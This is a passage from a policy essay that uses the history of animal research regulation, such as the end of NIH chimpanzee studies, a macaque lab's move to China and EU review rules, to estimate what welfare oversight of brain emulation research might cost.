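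When research moves to another species, method or country after a rule is introduced, the rule may not be the cause, because scientists also switch species and countries for money or better equipment. It helps to look for scientists who faced the same rules and didn't change, and for scientists who made the same change without facing the rules.

### Gaps in protection

American scientists would probably use many laboratory mice even if the Animal Welfare Act did not exempt them. Mice are also the most common laboratory mammals in the European Union, where the Directive protects them. An American university with federal grants has to put its mice through committee review anyway, so it avoids little oversight by choosing them. Mice are cheap, breed quickly and are easy to modify genetically. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* reported in July 2021 that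 scientists almost exclusively use mice for this kind of genetic modification. A private company could avoid some paperwork by choosing mice over hamsters, but it would probably have chosen mice without the exemption.

Young zebrafish would make a better test, because American rules protect them from hatching and EU rules only from first feeding. If researchers prefer unprotected animals, European laboratories should do a larger share of their zebrafish work between those two stages than American ones do. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. It would have to account for the transparency of zebrafish larvae, which gives researchers who want to watch a whole brain at work a reason to use them young whatever the rules. Coverage can matter in single cases, as it did for one institution that told the 2017 European review its zebrafish experiments had stopped.

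Brain mappers have gone from the worm to the fly, and they plan to map small fish next and mice later. This order runs from the smallest nervous system to the largest, and also from the least protected animals to the most protected. Size explains the order much better than avoidance of rules does, because mapping even a fly takes so much labour that a two-month approval process can't have had much effect on the choice.

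### The end of chimpanzee experiments

In 1995 NIH stopped breeding the chimpanzees it owned or supported, and in 2007 its advisers extended the breeding moratorium indefinitely. Because chimpanzees live for decades, the moratorium alone would not have ended the research until about 2037, by one estimate. In 2010 NIH decided to save $2 million a year by moving chimpanzees from a reserve facility in New Mexico, where invasive research was not allowed, to a primate centre where it was allowed. Animal rights activists, primate experts and the state's governor objected, and three senators asked for a study of whether science still needed chimpanzees.

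The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) found that only 53 of the more than 94,000 projects NIH was funding used chimpanzees. Of the 110 chimpanzee projects that NIH sponsored between 2001 and 2010, 44 were on hepatitis, 13 compared genomes, 11 were in neuroscience and 9 were on HIV. The committee concluded that most biomedical use of chimpanzees was unnecessary because researchers could use other animals, cells, computer models or human trials instead.

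The committee recommended that NIH fund a biomedical experiment on chimpanzees only if no other suitable model existed, researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people, and going without chimpanzees would "significantly slow or prevent important advancements" against serious disease. The last condition requires reviewers to estimate how much refusing an experiment would slow medical progress. If they could do this accurately, the rule would stop only the research that medicine could most easily do without.

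Accuracy is hard, though. After six months of work, the committee split evenly on whether developers of a hepatitis C vaccine needed chimpanzees, and it couldn't agree on whether using them would speed up development or by how much.

NIH accepted the criteria when the report came out in December 2011. In June 2013 it announced that it would keep only 50 chimpanzees in reserve, and it then phased out the biomedical projects that didn't qualify. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for any experiment that could harm one, whoever funded it. That November NIH's director, Francis Collins, ended the reserve. He said in NIH's statement that the agency had approved no new biomedical projects since June 2013, that it knew of nobody who had sought a permit, and that demand had fallen greatly. According to Dev's *NIH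 Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees*, NIH would fund only noninvasive work, such as observing the animals' behaviour, from May 2016.

It is unclear how much of the fall in demand the restrictions caused. Scientists who expected a refusal had little reason to apply, so the restrictions probably lowered the demand that Collins then cited. But chimpanzee research was also becoming less attractive for other reasons. Chimpanzees were once the main animal for testing vaccines against RSV, a common lung infection, and *The Development of Animal Models for Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Infection* attributes their decline to rising costs as well as ethical concern. For hepatitis B, *Mechanisms restricting hepatitis B virus cross-species transmission* lists ethics, cost and limited availability. Availability was itself limited partly by policy, since NIH had stopped breeding chimpanzees.

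### What replaced the chimpanzees

*Hepatitis B* describes work on several substitutes: macaques, tree shrews, woodchucks (which carry a related virus) and mice with the virus's genes added. Mice became the most popular because they are cheap and easy to manipulate. None does everything researchers want. Macaque liver cells, for example, need a human receptor before the virus can infect them, and an early attempt to supply it reached few cells.

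Hepatitis C was harder, because the virus reliably infects only the liver cells of humans and chimpanzees. *Assessment of hepatitis C virus permissiveness in iteratively genetically humanized mice* describes attempts to breed mice with enough human genes to carry it. But when chimpanzee research ended, vaccine developers lost their way of testing whether a candidate protects an animal with a working immune system against the virus, and they still had no replacement according to *Adapted hepatitis C virus clone infects innate immunity-deficient mouse hepatocytes*, published in January 2025.

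It is much less clear that losing access to chimpanzees delayed a hepatitis C vaccine. Hartlage and Kapoor (2021), in *Hepatitis C Virus Vaccine Research*, report that developers tested very few candidates for protection in chimpanzees even when they could, with mixed results. Only one candidate had reached a phase II trial, the stage that tests whether a vaccine works in people. It failed to prevent chronic infection among people who inject drugs, despite promising results in earlier tests. The virus is also hard to target because it mutates about ten times as fast as HIV and exists in many forms. Some of the delay would have happened even if chimpanzees had still been available.

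The possible loss is still large. Forecasts put new chronic infections at about 1.42 million a year until 2030. A vaccine that prevented a tenth of them would spare about 142,000 people a year, so even a one-year delay would matter far more than one would guess from the number of chimpanzee projects.

Some of the testing is now moving to people. The University of Oxford's *HIT (Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial)* plans to deliberately expose up to ten healthy volunteers to the virus, enrolling them in 2026 and 2027, as a step towards testing vaccines through deliberate exposure. The first stage collects blood from infected donors and was recruiting in July 2026, according to ISRCTN's *Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial (HIT)* (2026). Such a trial is easier to justify now that drugs cure over 95% of treated infections. Hartlage and Kapoor still wanted researchers to fill important gaps in their understanding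 of immunity first. Vaccine developers might have turned to volunteers even without the restrictions on chimpanzees, because the drugs made such trials possible and the animal evidence had proved unreliable.

### A monkey laboratory leaves Germany

Experiments on monkeys remain legal in Europe and the United States, so a laboratory that moves them elsewhere usually has a choice. The best-known case is Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who studied perception and cognition in macaques at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen.

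In 2014 the animal rights group SOKO Tierschutz placed an infiltrator in Nikos Logothetis's laboratory as a caretaker. He filmed about 100 hours of work over six months, and German television broadcast some of the footage, including a monkey vomiting, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people protested outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats. In 2015 he announced that he would finish his current monkey experiments and then work only on rodents. The University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with neuroscientist Professor Nikos* attributes his decision to months of threats. Logothetis also blamed a lack of support from his employer, according to Research Professional News, although the Max Planck Society said it would go on funding primate research.

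Animal protection authorities investigated and found no serious violations, according to Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). The group campaigns for animal research, and its account is sympathetic to Logothetis. In 2018 prosecutors nevertheless sought a penalty order against him and two of his staff for mistreating animals. Within a day of the news, the Max Planck Society announced that he would not conduct or supervise any animal experiments until the case was over, according to a Die Zeit article on the news page of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. He could therefore no longer lead the rodent work either. Scientists at the society protested that it had ignored the presumption of innocence, while the society maintained that it was poor animal welfare that endangered German research. A court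 dismissed the case that December.

In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he was moving to Shanghai to direct a new primate centre with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo. By September 2022 most of his team had followed, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club* (2022).

The approval rules probably had little to do with his departure. None of these accounts mentions a refused licence, and he gave up monkeys while his employer was still willing to fund primate research. Animal welfare law affected him through the prosecution, because he lost the right to lead experiments before any court had judged the evidence. Activism is a much better explanation than the rules for why he stopped using monkeys in Tübingen, because the infiltrator's film led to both the threats and the investigation.

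Activism doesn't explain why he went to Shanghai, however, or why he moved five years after giving up monkeys. In an interview with *Science* reproduced by Speaking of Research (2020), he called the opportunity there scientifically "incredible". The new building was to hold up to 6,000 primates, many of them genetically modified, and he found the authorities and the public much more accepting. The city of Shanghai and the Chinese Academy of Sciences both fund the centre. Senior scientists who didn't work on monkeys were also leaving for China. Wolfgang Baumeister, another Max Planck director, who studies the structure of molecules, had moved to Shanghai in 2019 without facing such a campaign. Briefly's *Why I moved my research to China from Germany* gives Germany's mandatory retirement as one reason for his move.

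Andreas Kreiter, who studies macaque brains at the University of Bremen, had trouble with the regulator itself. The Scientist's *German monkey studies nixed* reported that in 2008, after the regional parliament had called for an end to his work, the department that approves animal research told him it would not renew his licence. He said he would appeal and seek an injunction. Duke Science & Society's *The changing face of primate research* later described him as still using macaques after sixteen years of threats, including one against his three-year-old child. Kreiter stayed despite the refusal and the threats. Two scientists can't show how most would react, but the contrast between them counts against any simple link between strict licensing and emigration.

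### Where monkey research grew

European use of monkeys fell 42%, from 10,449 in 2005 to 6,095 in 2011, according to Franz-Josef Kaup of the German Primate Center. Mice Times' *Experiments in East Asia* (2016), a newsletter from a society that defends animal research, quotes him and presents the fall as a sign that experiments were moving to China. The Directive took effect only in 2013, so it can't have done much to cause the fall. Kaup attributes the fall mainly to British drug companies, which had almost stopped doing monkey studies at home. He thinks they probably now pay Asian firms to do them, but admits it is difficult to prove where and how.

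Most of China's growth seems to be new research rather than research moved from elsewhere. The Economist attributes the increase in China and Japan mainly to domestic programmes. Several laboratories there maintain lines of genetically modified monkeys, which no European or American laboratory did in 2021. Monkeys with human disease genes could be better models of brain disorders than mice, which gives Western scientists a reason to go there unrelated to avoiding paperwork.

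Some researchers split their work between countries or move it abroad. Grégoire Courtine, who develops implants for people with paralysis, told Mice Times that he did complex experiments in Switzerland and those that needed large numbers of animals in Beijing. Anna Wang Roe closed her laboratory at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee to direct an institute in Zhejiang, hoping that its equipment and monkeys would help her work out how the parts of the brain connect.

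Problems with the supply of monkeys then made moving more attractive. American laboratories had imported most of theirs from China, which banned exports of wild animals in early 2020 to reduce the risk of disease. The Economist reported shortages in the United States and even in China, where neuroscience was expanding faster than the monkey farms. *Towards a comprehensive view of the herpes B virus* dates the end of the ban to May 2022. By that September the major airlines no longer carried primates as cargo, so foreign scientists who wanted to use Poo's modified monkeys would have to travel to Shanghai. Neither the export ban nor the airlines' policy came from a welfare committee.

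PETA, the animal rights organisation, accused Logothetis of "ethics dumping", meaning doing abroad what he couldn't get away with at home. It asked the Journal of Neurophysiology to reject his work from China, but the editor refused to judge papers by country. Speaking of Research replied that the European Commission uses the term for practices such as working without ethical approval, and that this doesn't describe animal research in China. That is a fair answer, but monkeys may still be worse off there. Kaup told Mice Times that Chinese laboratories meet the welfare requirements of their foreign clients, but the journalist Katrin Zöfel thought that they otherwise didn't follow welfare guidelines as Europeans do. If she is right, driving a laboratory out of Europe could leave more monkeys living in worse conditions.

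### Programmes to replace animal tests

For a long time, European law produced little of the replacement that the 3Rs are supposed to bring about. Eurogroup for Animals, a campaigning organisation, notes that the 2017 review found slow uptake of animal-free methods because of the cost of new equipment, scientists' lack of training, and poor communication about what was available. The group also complains that authorities approve almost every project. If so, reviewers rarely use their power to refuse one when an alternative exists. In EU Reporter's *EU review of #AnimalExperiments 'is a missed opportunity for change'*, a coalition of campaigners criticised the Commission for setting no timetable to end monkey experiments. FEAM's *Use of animals in scientific research* (2018) summarises a meeting that year at which a drug industry representative said that the Directive did not in principle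 appear to block scientific progress. Despite their opposite interests, campaigners and industry both thought that the law had left most animal research in place.

Governments have since gone further. In April 2025 the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies (drugs made from immune proteins). The same month, NIH announced a shift towards methods based on human biology. Britain published a strategy for replacing animals in November 2025, and the European Commission has been working on a roadmap for ending animal tests of chemical safety.

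Concern for animal welfare and the poor predictions from animal tests both motivated these programmes. The American agencies put most weight on prediction, because most drugs that look safe and effective in animals fail in people, and they presented fewer animal experiments as a further benefit. Welfare counted for more in Europe, where Britain's strategy followed an election promise to phase out animal testing and the European Commission promised its roadmap in response to a petition signed by over a million people.

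Companies run many of these tests because regulators expect them, so the FDA is also relaxing a testing requirement of its own. If drugs then reach patients sooner, that change will be the reason, and the improvement won't be evidence that welfare rules place little burden on research.

These programmes mostly concern the testing of drugs and chemicals, and they will probably change neuroscience more slowly. Stefan Treue, who directs the German Primate Center, told The Economist that scientists can understand how the brain works only by watching it in living creatures. He has an interest in saying so because he works on monkeys, but no one has yet grown a cell culture that can see.

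### From review to prohibition

More research seems to move elsewhere as rules shift from review towards prohibition. There is little sign that ordinary review, like the mouse team's, has driven many scientists to other species or countries. The near-ban on chimpanzee experiments ended NIH's biomedical work on them within about five years, and some of that research moved to mice, macaques and finally human volunteers.

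Governments tend to prohibit the research that scientists can most easily give up. Chimpanzees were used in 0.056% of NIH's projects when the Institute of Medicine reported, and when Collins announced the end of the programme, he assured people that research on other primates would continue. Nobody has tried the same with mice. A ban on using animals that thousands of laboratories depend on would probably redirect far more research, and the end of chimpanzee research is a poor guide to how much.

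## Where emulation research resembles animal research and where it differs

The costs of animal research rules can predict what welfare oversight would cost emulation research only if the two kinds of oversight would work in similar ways, as the argument's second premise claims. Emulation research has two stages. Researchers first collect data from real brains, and animal rules already apply to much of that work. Then they build and run software, which no animal rule covers. Some features of software would make it cheaper to oversee than animals, and others would make it more expensive. A few could raise or lower the cost, depending on how governments wrote the law.

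### The animals behind an emulation

Virtual laboratory animals might one day spare real ones. But nobody can run animal tests in software until there are accurate simulations, and building those will probably take tests on real animals, as Sandberg noted in a talk described in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers emulate a brain. They record the activity of a living animal's neurons with microscopes or electrodes, map the wiring after the animal dies, and then adjust a computer model until it fits both sets of data. The report covers worms, flies, zebrafish, mice and humans, and finds that the models are "severely data-constrained". According to a short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main barrier to better emulations is a shortage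 of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms.

Data are severely lacking even for small animals. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while picking out each spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends. Very few datasets combine the activity and the wiring of the same individual. Recordings alone often aren't enough either, because many different settings of a model can reproduce them. To tell these settings apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by genetically modifying neurons so that light switches them on or off, and then seeing how the rest of the brain responds.

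The animal record is direct evidence about this stage, because the mouse team from the earlier example would need permission for these interventions, at least in Europe or with an American federal grant. It would probably also need several amendments. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as a loop in which a model's failures show researchers what to measure next. A team in that loop can't apply for its next experiment until it has seen where the last model fails, so its waits for permission would tend to come one after another, each delaying the whole project.

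Carboncopies agrees that recording from living brains remains difficult, but argues that the mapping of brain structure has advanced so far that it is no longer the main challenge. If so, recordings are now scarcer than wiring maps, and they are also the part that needs project authorisation in the EU, because they require a living animal.

Animal research rules have hardly affected emulation research so far, because so much of it uses worms and flies, which neither American nor EU rules protect. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that the field first gather complete data on worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, and attempt mammals later. According to the companion summary, ethical constraints around animal and human welfare will probably grow as the brains get larger.

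Animal research rules would burden a mouse team's data collection even if nobody had proposed welfare rules for software, so that burden is not a cost of protecting emulations. It matters for forecasting when emulation will arrive, but an estimate of what new oversight would cost has to leave it out and count only the software stage.

### Where software would be cheaper to oversee

Much of animal welfare policy concerns animals' daily lives. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* lists the size and cleanliness of housing, contact with other animals, the chance to behave normally, and veterinary care. An emulated mouse needs no cage or vet, and a committee would have no animal rooms to inspect every six months. The saving for oversight would be limited to the inspections, the housing standards and their paperwork, because a good laboratory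 would feed and house its mice decently even without rules.

Some of these needs would have software equivalents. An emulated brain can't function properly without an emulated body and something to sense, as io9 explains. Sandberg suggested that a virtual world might be too boring for its inhabitants. But once a programmer improves a virtual cage, every later emulation can use a copy. This difference in housing makes emulations cheaper to oversee than animals.

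Pain relief might be cheaper too. Sandberg proposed virtual painkillers, or leaving pain signals out of the model, and either change would carry over to every copy, whereas a mouse needs anaesthetic each time. However, a model without pain no longer reproduces the whole brain, so it may give misleading results in studies of stress, fear or learning from punishment, and it is useless for testing painkillers. Removing pain also wouldn't remove all suffering, as Ars Technica pointed out in its article on Sandberg's work. An emulated rat might still be frightened or confused.

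Scientists have been considering a similar change to live animals, altering their genes so that they feel less pain. *No Pain, No Gain?* defends doing this to most research animals, while *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* examines whether it complies with the 3Rs as Russell and Burch first set them out. A committee for emulations would face the same dispute. Painless work might still need review, since the EU Directive has a severity class for procedures in which the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. Leaving pain out of an emulation would probably lower an experiment's severity and shorten its review without exempting it.

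Software is also easier to monitor than live animals. Researchers can log a run, pause it, and restore it from a saved state. An inspector could read the logs from an office, and the program could stop automatically whenever a measure of distress passed a limit. With live animals, inspectors see what is happening on the day they visit.

A complete log of a simulated mouse brain with 70 million neurons, storing one bit per neuron per millisecond to show whether it fired, would take 8.75 gigabytes per simulated second, or about 31 terabytes per simulated hour, before compression. The team could instead save the starting state and the inputs, which take far less space, and repeat the run if an inspector asked. But if the emulation suffered in the original run, repeating the run would make it suffer again. Forethought's *Project Ideas* raises similar questions about today's AI systems, including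 what a developer would have to store, how much space it would take, and when storage is compatible with users' privacy. An emulated mouse has no users, so privacy is mostly not a concern until someone emulates a person.

Restoring a saved state doesn't undo harm either. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations might undergo "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. He thought this less bad than ordinary death, which is permanent. But any pain the emulation felt before the restoration still happened, so a backup reduces the harm of a fatal experiment more than that of a painful one. Logs and backups should make oversight cheaper if inspectors know what to look for in them.

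### AI tools for writing and screening applications

Software may also shorten the paperwork. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI tools for the committees that oversee animal research, human volunteers and biosafety. It describes a test at the University of Pittsburgh, where researchers used OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini to look for common errors in animal protocols before the committee saw them. On average, at least 80% of the errors the tools flagged were real, but this figure doesn't show how many errors they missed. The tools had trouble with information in tables, such as the classification of drugs and of pain and distress, and human experts still reviewed every protocol.

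Much of the wait for approval comes from sending protocols back to the scientist, so even modest screening could save time. For example, software that caught a missing dose before submission would prevent some of these returns.

Hosseini and colleagues would nevertheless limit AI in animal review to standard wording and formatting. Staff have to check its output, which can use up the time saved. If the same company's model drafts an application and then reviews it, the review may be too favourable. Protocols also list room numbers and staff assignments, which could endanger people if they leaked to extremists. The accuracy problems may shrink as models improve, but the article's main objection is that a researcher who lets a program write the ethics section may never think the ethics through, and a committee that relies on a summary may stop reading closely.

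These tools help animal committees too, so they would lower the cost of oversight without making emulations cheaper to oversee than mice. Hosseini and colleagues describe a proposal to tune AI reviewers on a committee's past decisions, which would put emulation committees at a disadvantage at first because new committees have no past decisions to use. But a program can compare the log of an emulation run directly with the approved plan, which isn't possible for an operation on a mouse.

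### Where software would be dearer to oversee

The EU Directive's needle threshold works because scientists broadly agree on what hurts a mouse. They have no such agreement about software, and Sandberg told Live Science that he didn't expect one, since there is no easy way to prove that a program suffers. He thought the first useful evidence might come from a human emulation that could answer questions about how it felt. But oversight would probably begin with harder cases, because researchers are likely to emulate animals first, and Chomanski expects consciousness to be even harder to establish in animal-like emulations than in humanlike ones.

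Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, regulators could provisionally treat an emulated mouse as a mouse and borrow that threshold and the Directive's severity classes. But much of what researchers would do to an emulation has no counterpart in a living animal. A team might run a model many times with most of its connections at the wrong strength while fitting it, or delete a brain region and restore it a minute later. No severity class covers these procedures, and a badly fitted model might produce the seizure-like activity that Sandberg found hard to interpret.

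It is also unclear when a half-built model would start to count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues admit that the field has no standard way to evaluate its models and doesn't know which biological details are essential. Regulators would therefore have no established scientific test to write into law.

A preprint, *The Mousing Problem* (2026), argues more hopefully that digital suffering is becoming measurable. It interprets three experiments with genetically altered mice as showing that how a brain became more intelligent affects how much it suffers. But its mapping from those mice to AI systems is provisional, and it relies on Eon's fly as a turning point, although that model is far from a full copy of a fly.

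Without a clear sign of suffering, reviewers would have to argue each case. American animal committees agreed most about pain because they had detailed criteria for it, but emulation reviewers would have no such criteria. The lack of a clear trigger for review and a severity scale would probably be the largest extra cost of overseeing emulations. If governments set the trigger low to be safe, many teams would also have to seek approval for models that feel nothing.

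The number of experiments would also raise costs if the rules keep their present form. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, expects a digital brain to let scientists run "countless virtual experiments". One modelling team could start more runs in an afternoon than the number of protocols and amendments a large university's animal committee approves in a year, so reviewing each run separately would be impractical. Even requiring approval only for each new kind of run would slow software work more than animal work, because a wait of several weeks is long compared with an experiment that takes an hour to set up.

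Reduction, one of the 3Rs, requires a committee to be able to count subjects. Mice are easy to count, but it isn't obvious whether a thousand runs of one emulation involve one subject or a thousand. Counting hours instead wouldn't solve the problem, because programs can run at different speeds. Ars Technica mentions software brains that run a million times faster than ours, and at that speed one minute of computing would contain nearly two years of experience. Nobody can run a detailed model of a large brain nearly that fast today, but a law based on hours would have to specify whether it meant computing time or experienced time.

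Governments could avoid most of this burden by approving whole programmes of work, as British project licences already do for animals. A licence for emulations could specify the permitted stimuli, the maximum length of a run, and when the program must stop. A team could then make thousands of runs under one approval, and review would cost far less per experiment than it does for animals. The many short runs make oversight more expensive only if governments copy the American protocol too closely.

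Emulation research also has few potential reviewers. The United States has thousands of people who have served on an animal committee or trained for one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. The people best able to judge an application would often be the applicant's colleagues or competitors.

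There is also no settled practice for reviewing emulation research. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) observed that people had called for such committees without seriously considering their design, and sketched one based on the committees for human volunteers, animals and biosafety. In 2026, *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, on the Blog of the APA, was still asking whether future machines might deserve review at all. In *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, a public health physician who was applying for a grant asked for help with a proposal to have a panel of AI models from different developers review AI safety tests for welfare concerns.

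Animal research committees remain inconsistent after decades of practice. Hosseini and colleagues cite a review of studies on how these committees make decisions, which found no standard method for judging whether an experiment is ethically acceptable. Committees for emulation research would probably vary at least as much. But the field is small enough that a single national panel could probably review every emulation project in a country. Researchers would then avoid the duplicate reviews that animal scientists complain about, and the panel would gain experience faster than dozens of university committees could.

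### Whom the rules would reach

Whether mouse research in the United States is subject to oversight depends largely on whether it receives public money. If Congress or NIH extended the same approach to software, a university team with a federal grant would need approval for its emulated mouse, while a company using investors' money might not. That gap would matter more for emulation than for most animal research. Zanichelli and colleagues think that startups and focused research organisations (independent teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset) may be better suited than university laboratories to the large engineering projects ahead. Their co-author Philip Shiu works for Eon Systems, so they have some interest in that conclusion, but the cost of the work supports it. The companion summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low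 hundreds of millions of dollars, and emulating a mouse over a billion.

A rule modelled on the EU Directive would also cover companies, so the same company might face full review in Munich and none in San Francisco. Congress could also regulate private laboratories, as the Animal Welfare Act does for some species, but it would have to pass new legislation because the Act's definition of an animal doesn't include software.

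It is also doubtful that any such rule would apply to the emulations that will probably arrive first. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish within three to eight years. One of its researchers helped to write the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, so this isn't an independent forecast. Real flies have no protection, so under Sandberg's principle emulated flies would have none either. *Animal Research Regulation* notes that reviewers could even credit a laboratory for replacing mammals with insects, as an application of the 3Rs. Protection for real zebrafish, however, depends on their stage of development, so regulators would have to decide how old an emulated larva was.

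If governments followed those boundaries, oversight would place almost no burden on the field until the first fish emulation, and possibly little until the first mouse emulation. Governments might choose to go further because emulations are easy to copy, so researchers could create more emulated flies than any laboratory has ever kept. Some people who doubt that a single fly matters much might feel differently about a billion of them.

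An emulation would be easier to move abroad than a monkey laboratory. Logothetis needed a new building in Shanghai and staff willing to follow him there, whereas a company could copy a finished emulation to a foreign server in hours or days. But the laboratories that supply its data would take longer to move. The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, which would be hard to move or hide. Chomanski suggests that monitoring electricity use might reveal secret emulation laboratories.

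A government could also apply its rule to researchers based in the country, so that a company in Germany would need approval wherever its program ran. That would stop a company from avoiding review by renting foreign computers, but not by moving its staff abroad. Chomanski worries that countries might compete for the research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and says he isn't sure how to solve this.

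*Digital minds governance*, a summary of interviews, reports that all 25 interviewees who discussed international contact between experts thought it robustly positive. Several thought China might in some ways be more open than Western countries to considering digital minds. People who agree to be interviewed on this subject probably take it more seriously than most officials do, so their unanimity doesn't show that governments would cooperate. Without cooperation, strict rules in one country would probably drive software work abroad more easily than they drove animal work. For the field as a whole, that would mean less delay but also less protection.

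### Chomanski's case against copying the committees

Even rules that covered every laboratory might protect emulations poorly. Chomanski's argument for this begins with how vulnerable emulations are. Following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he considers someone extremely vulnerable when they need something to flourish, only one other party can provide it, and that party is free to refuse. An emulation is close to this condition because anyone with access to its computer can alter or erase it.

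Chomanski explains why this matters with a thought experiment. A genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child who would probably have a decent life. But the child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it, at the press of a button. Accepting would be harmless if everyone were perfectly just, since Balthasar would never abuse the device, and plainly wrong if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Among ordinary people, who mostly look after themselves, whether accepting is wrong depends on whether institutions can restrain Balthasar. Chomanski thinks the same is true of a scientist who creates an emulation.

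But ordinary people would also run those institutions. Chomanski expects interest groups to capture a body that licensed the creators of emulations. Officials could monitor emulations as child protection services monitor families, but he cites studies in which investigations by those services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He notes that ethics boards that review research on people have critics, and that more neutral researchers have no workable way to tell how well the boards perform. He also doubts that extending the Animal Welfare Act would help, because it has gaps and is weakly enforced, and he cites one legal scholar who argues that it harms animals.

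He concludes that emulations would be safer if they could choose among competing protectors. Humanlike emulations could earn money and hire protection agencies, which would have a commercial reason to look for clients in distress. They could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. He admits that this wouldn't work for an emulated mouse, which can't sign a contract or say what it wants. For animals, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This might tempt people to hope for abuse or to profit from it, so he adds that companies might sell liability insurance to the creators of emulations and help limit such lawsuits.

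If lawsuits replaced committee approval, a laboratory could start an experiment without waiting, but it would pay insurance premiums and sometimes legal fees. A cautious company might also abandon an experiment because it couldn't predict what a court would call abuse. Abandoned experiments are the hardest cost to measure, so a system of lawsuits could look cheaper than committees even if it weren't.

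Lawsuits would also face the problem of evidence. To win, an outsider would have to show that a program had suffered, and a judge would have no better test for that than a committee would. Chomanski's objections to committees are strongest where officials have bad incentives, but competing protectors would do no better than a single regulator if nobody knows what to look for.

Defenders of committees can reply that a weak model is still a start. The philosopher John Basl, whom Chomanski quotes, thinks researchers are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare without oversight and training, and a committee doesn't have to be perfect to help with that. Animal research gives this some support, since the changes that Swedish committees required were mostly meant to reduce the animals' suffering. Chomanski's evidence on ethics boards is also too weak for his conclusion, because there is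 no way to measure whether the boards work, so they may.

If a government began with light review of brain emulation and tightened it as evidence about suffering improved, the early costs would be a poor guide to the later ones. Costs in the first years would look as low as those recorded for animal research rules, then rise, perhaps just as researchers began emulating mammals.

Bostrom warned against assuming that what suits animals will suit digital minds, but he also denied that uncertainty about machine experience is a reason to do nothing. He imagines two pest exterminators about to release poison gas into a sealed building when one hears what may be a knock from inside. The other says it might be the wind, and since they can't be sure, they may as well start. Bostrom thinks developers in a similar position should at least take whatever precautions are easy and inexpensive. For instance,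 a laboratory could save an emulation's state before deleting it, or stop a run if the emulation seemed to be having a seizure, without waiting for a committee to approve either step.

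## What other restricted research suggests

Animal research is the usual comparison for predicting what oversight of emulation will cost, because the first emulations will copy animals. But governments have also restricted other kinds of research, for reasons that might apply equally well to emulations.

### The reference-class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate a 60-year-old man's chance of dying within ten years. He smokes and runs marathons. The death rate among smokers suggests a high risk, and the rate among marathon runners suggests a low one. The insurer could look only at 60-year-old men who do both, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The forecast depends on which group the forecaster picks, and the data don't determine which group is right.

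The narrowest reference class, past oversight of emulations, is empty, so a forecaster has to use a wider one. An emulated mouse fits into several. It resembles a laboratory animal. It also resembles brain tissue grown in a dish, because nobody can test whether it feels anything, and it could become politically contentious, as embryonic stem cells did. An emulated human would resemble a human volunteer.

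Asking what caused each past delay, and whether the same cause would affect emulation, is more useful than averaging the classes, because the average depends on which ones the forecaster included. Committee review delays researchers while they wait for a decision, and a funding ban delays them while they find other money. For a company with rich investors, committee review might cause a delay and a funding ban might cause almost none.

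### Research on human volunteers

American universities submit research on people to institutional review boards, committees that weigh the risks to volunteers and check that they will understand what they are agreeing to. If governments treated emulated humans as persons, these boards would probably be a better guide to oversight than animal committees.

In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) measured how long five University of California campuses took to approve 807 trials of drugs and medical devices in 2014. The table gives the median time from submission to approval for several overlapping groups of trials.

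| Type of trial | Median days to approval |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | 60 |
| Run at several sites | 63 |
| Needed a check on who pays for patients' care | 73 |
| Needed a separate scientific review | 77 |
| Needed a biosafety review | 81 |
| Privately funded | 84 |

Extra reviews seem to explain much of the variation. At three of the campuses, only 15% of trials needed three or more reviews by other bodies, and the median wait was 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. If the whole wait delayed the work, it would lengthen a three-year project by 5 to 8%, compared with about 4.5% for the 49 days that Washington University in St. Louis takes to review an animal protocol. Animal review isn't always faster, though. The animal committee at UCSF, one of the five campuses, takes 10 to 12 weeks, as long as many of these trials waited.

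The true waits were probably somewhat longer, because the study included only trials that the boards both received and approved during 2014. A trial that arrived in September and took five months would be missing. This also weakens one of the study's more encouraging results, a fall in the median wait from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Caligiuri and colleagues attribute the fall to monthly feedback given to the boards, but trials that arrived later in the year had to be approved faster to be included.

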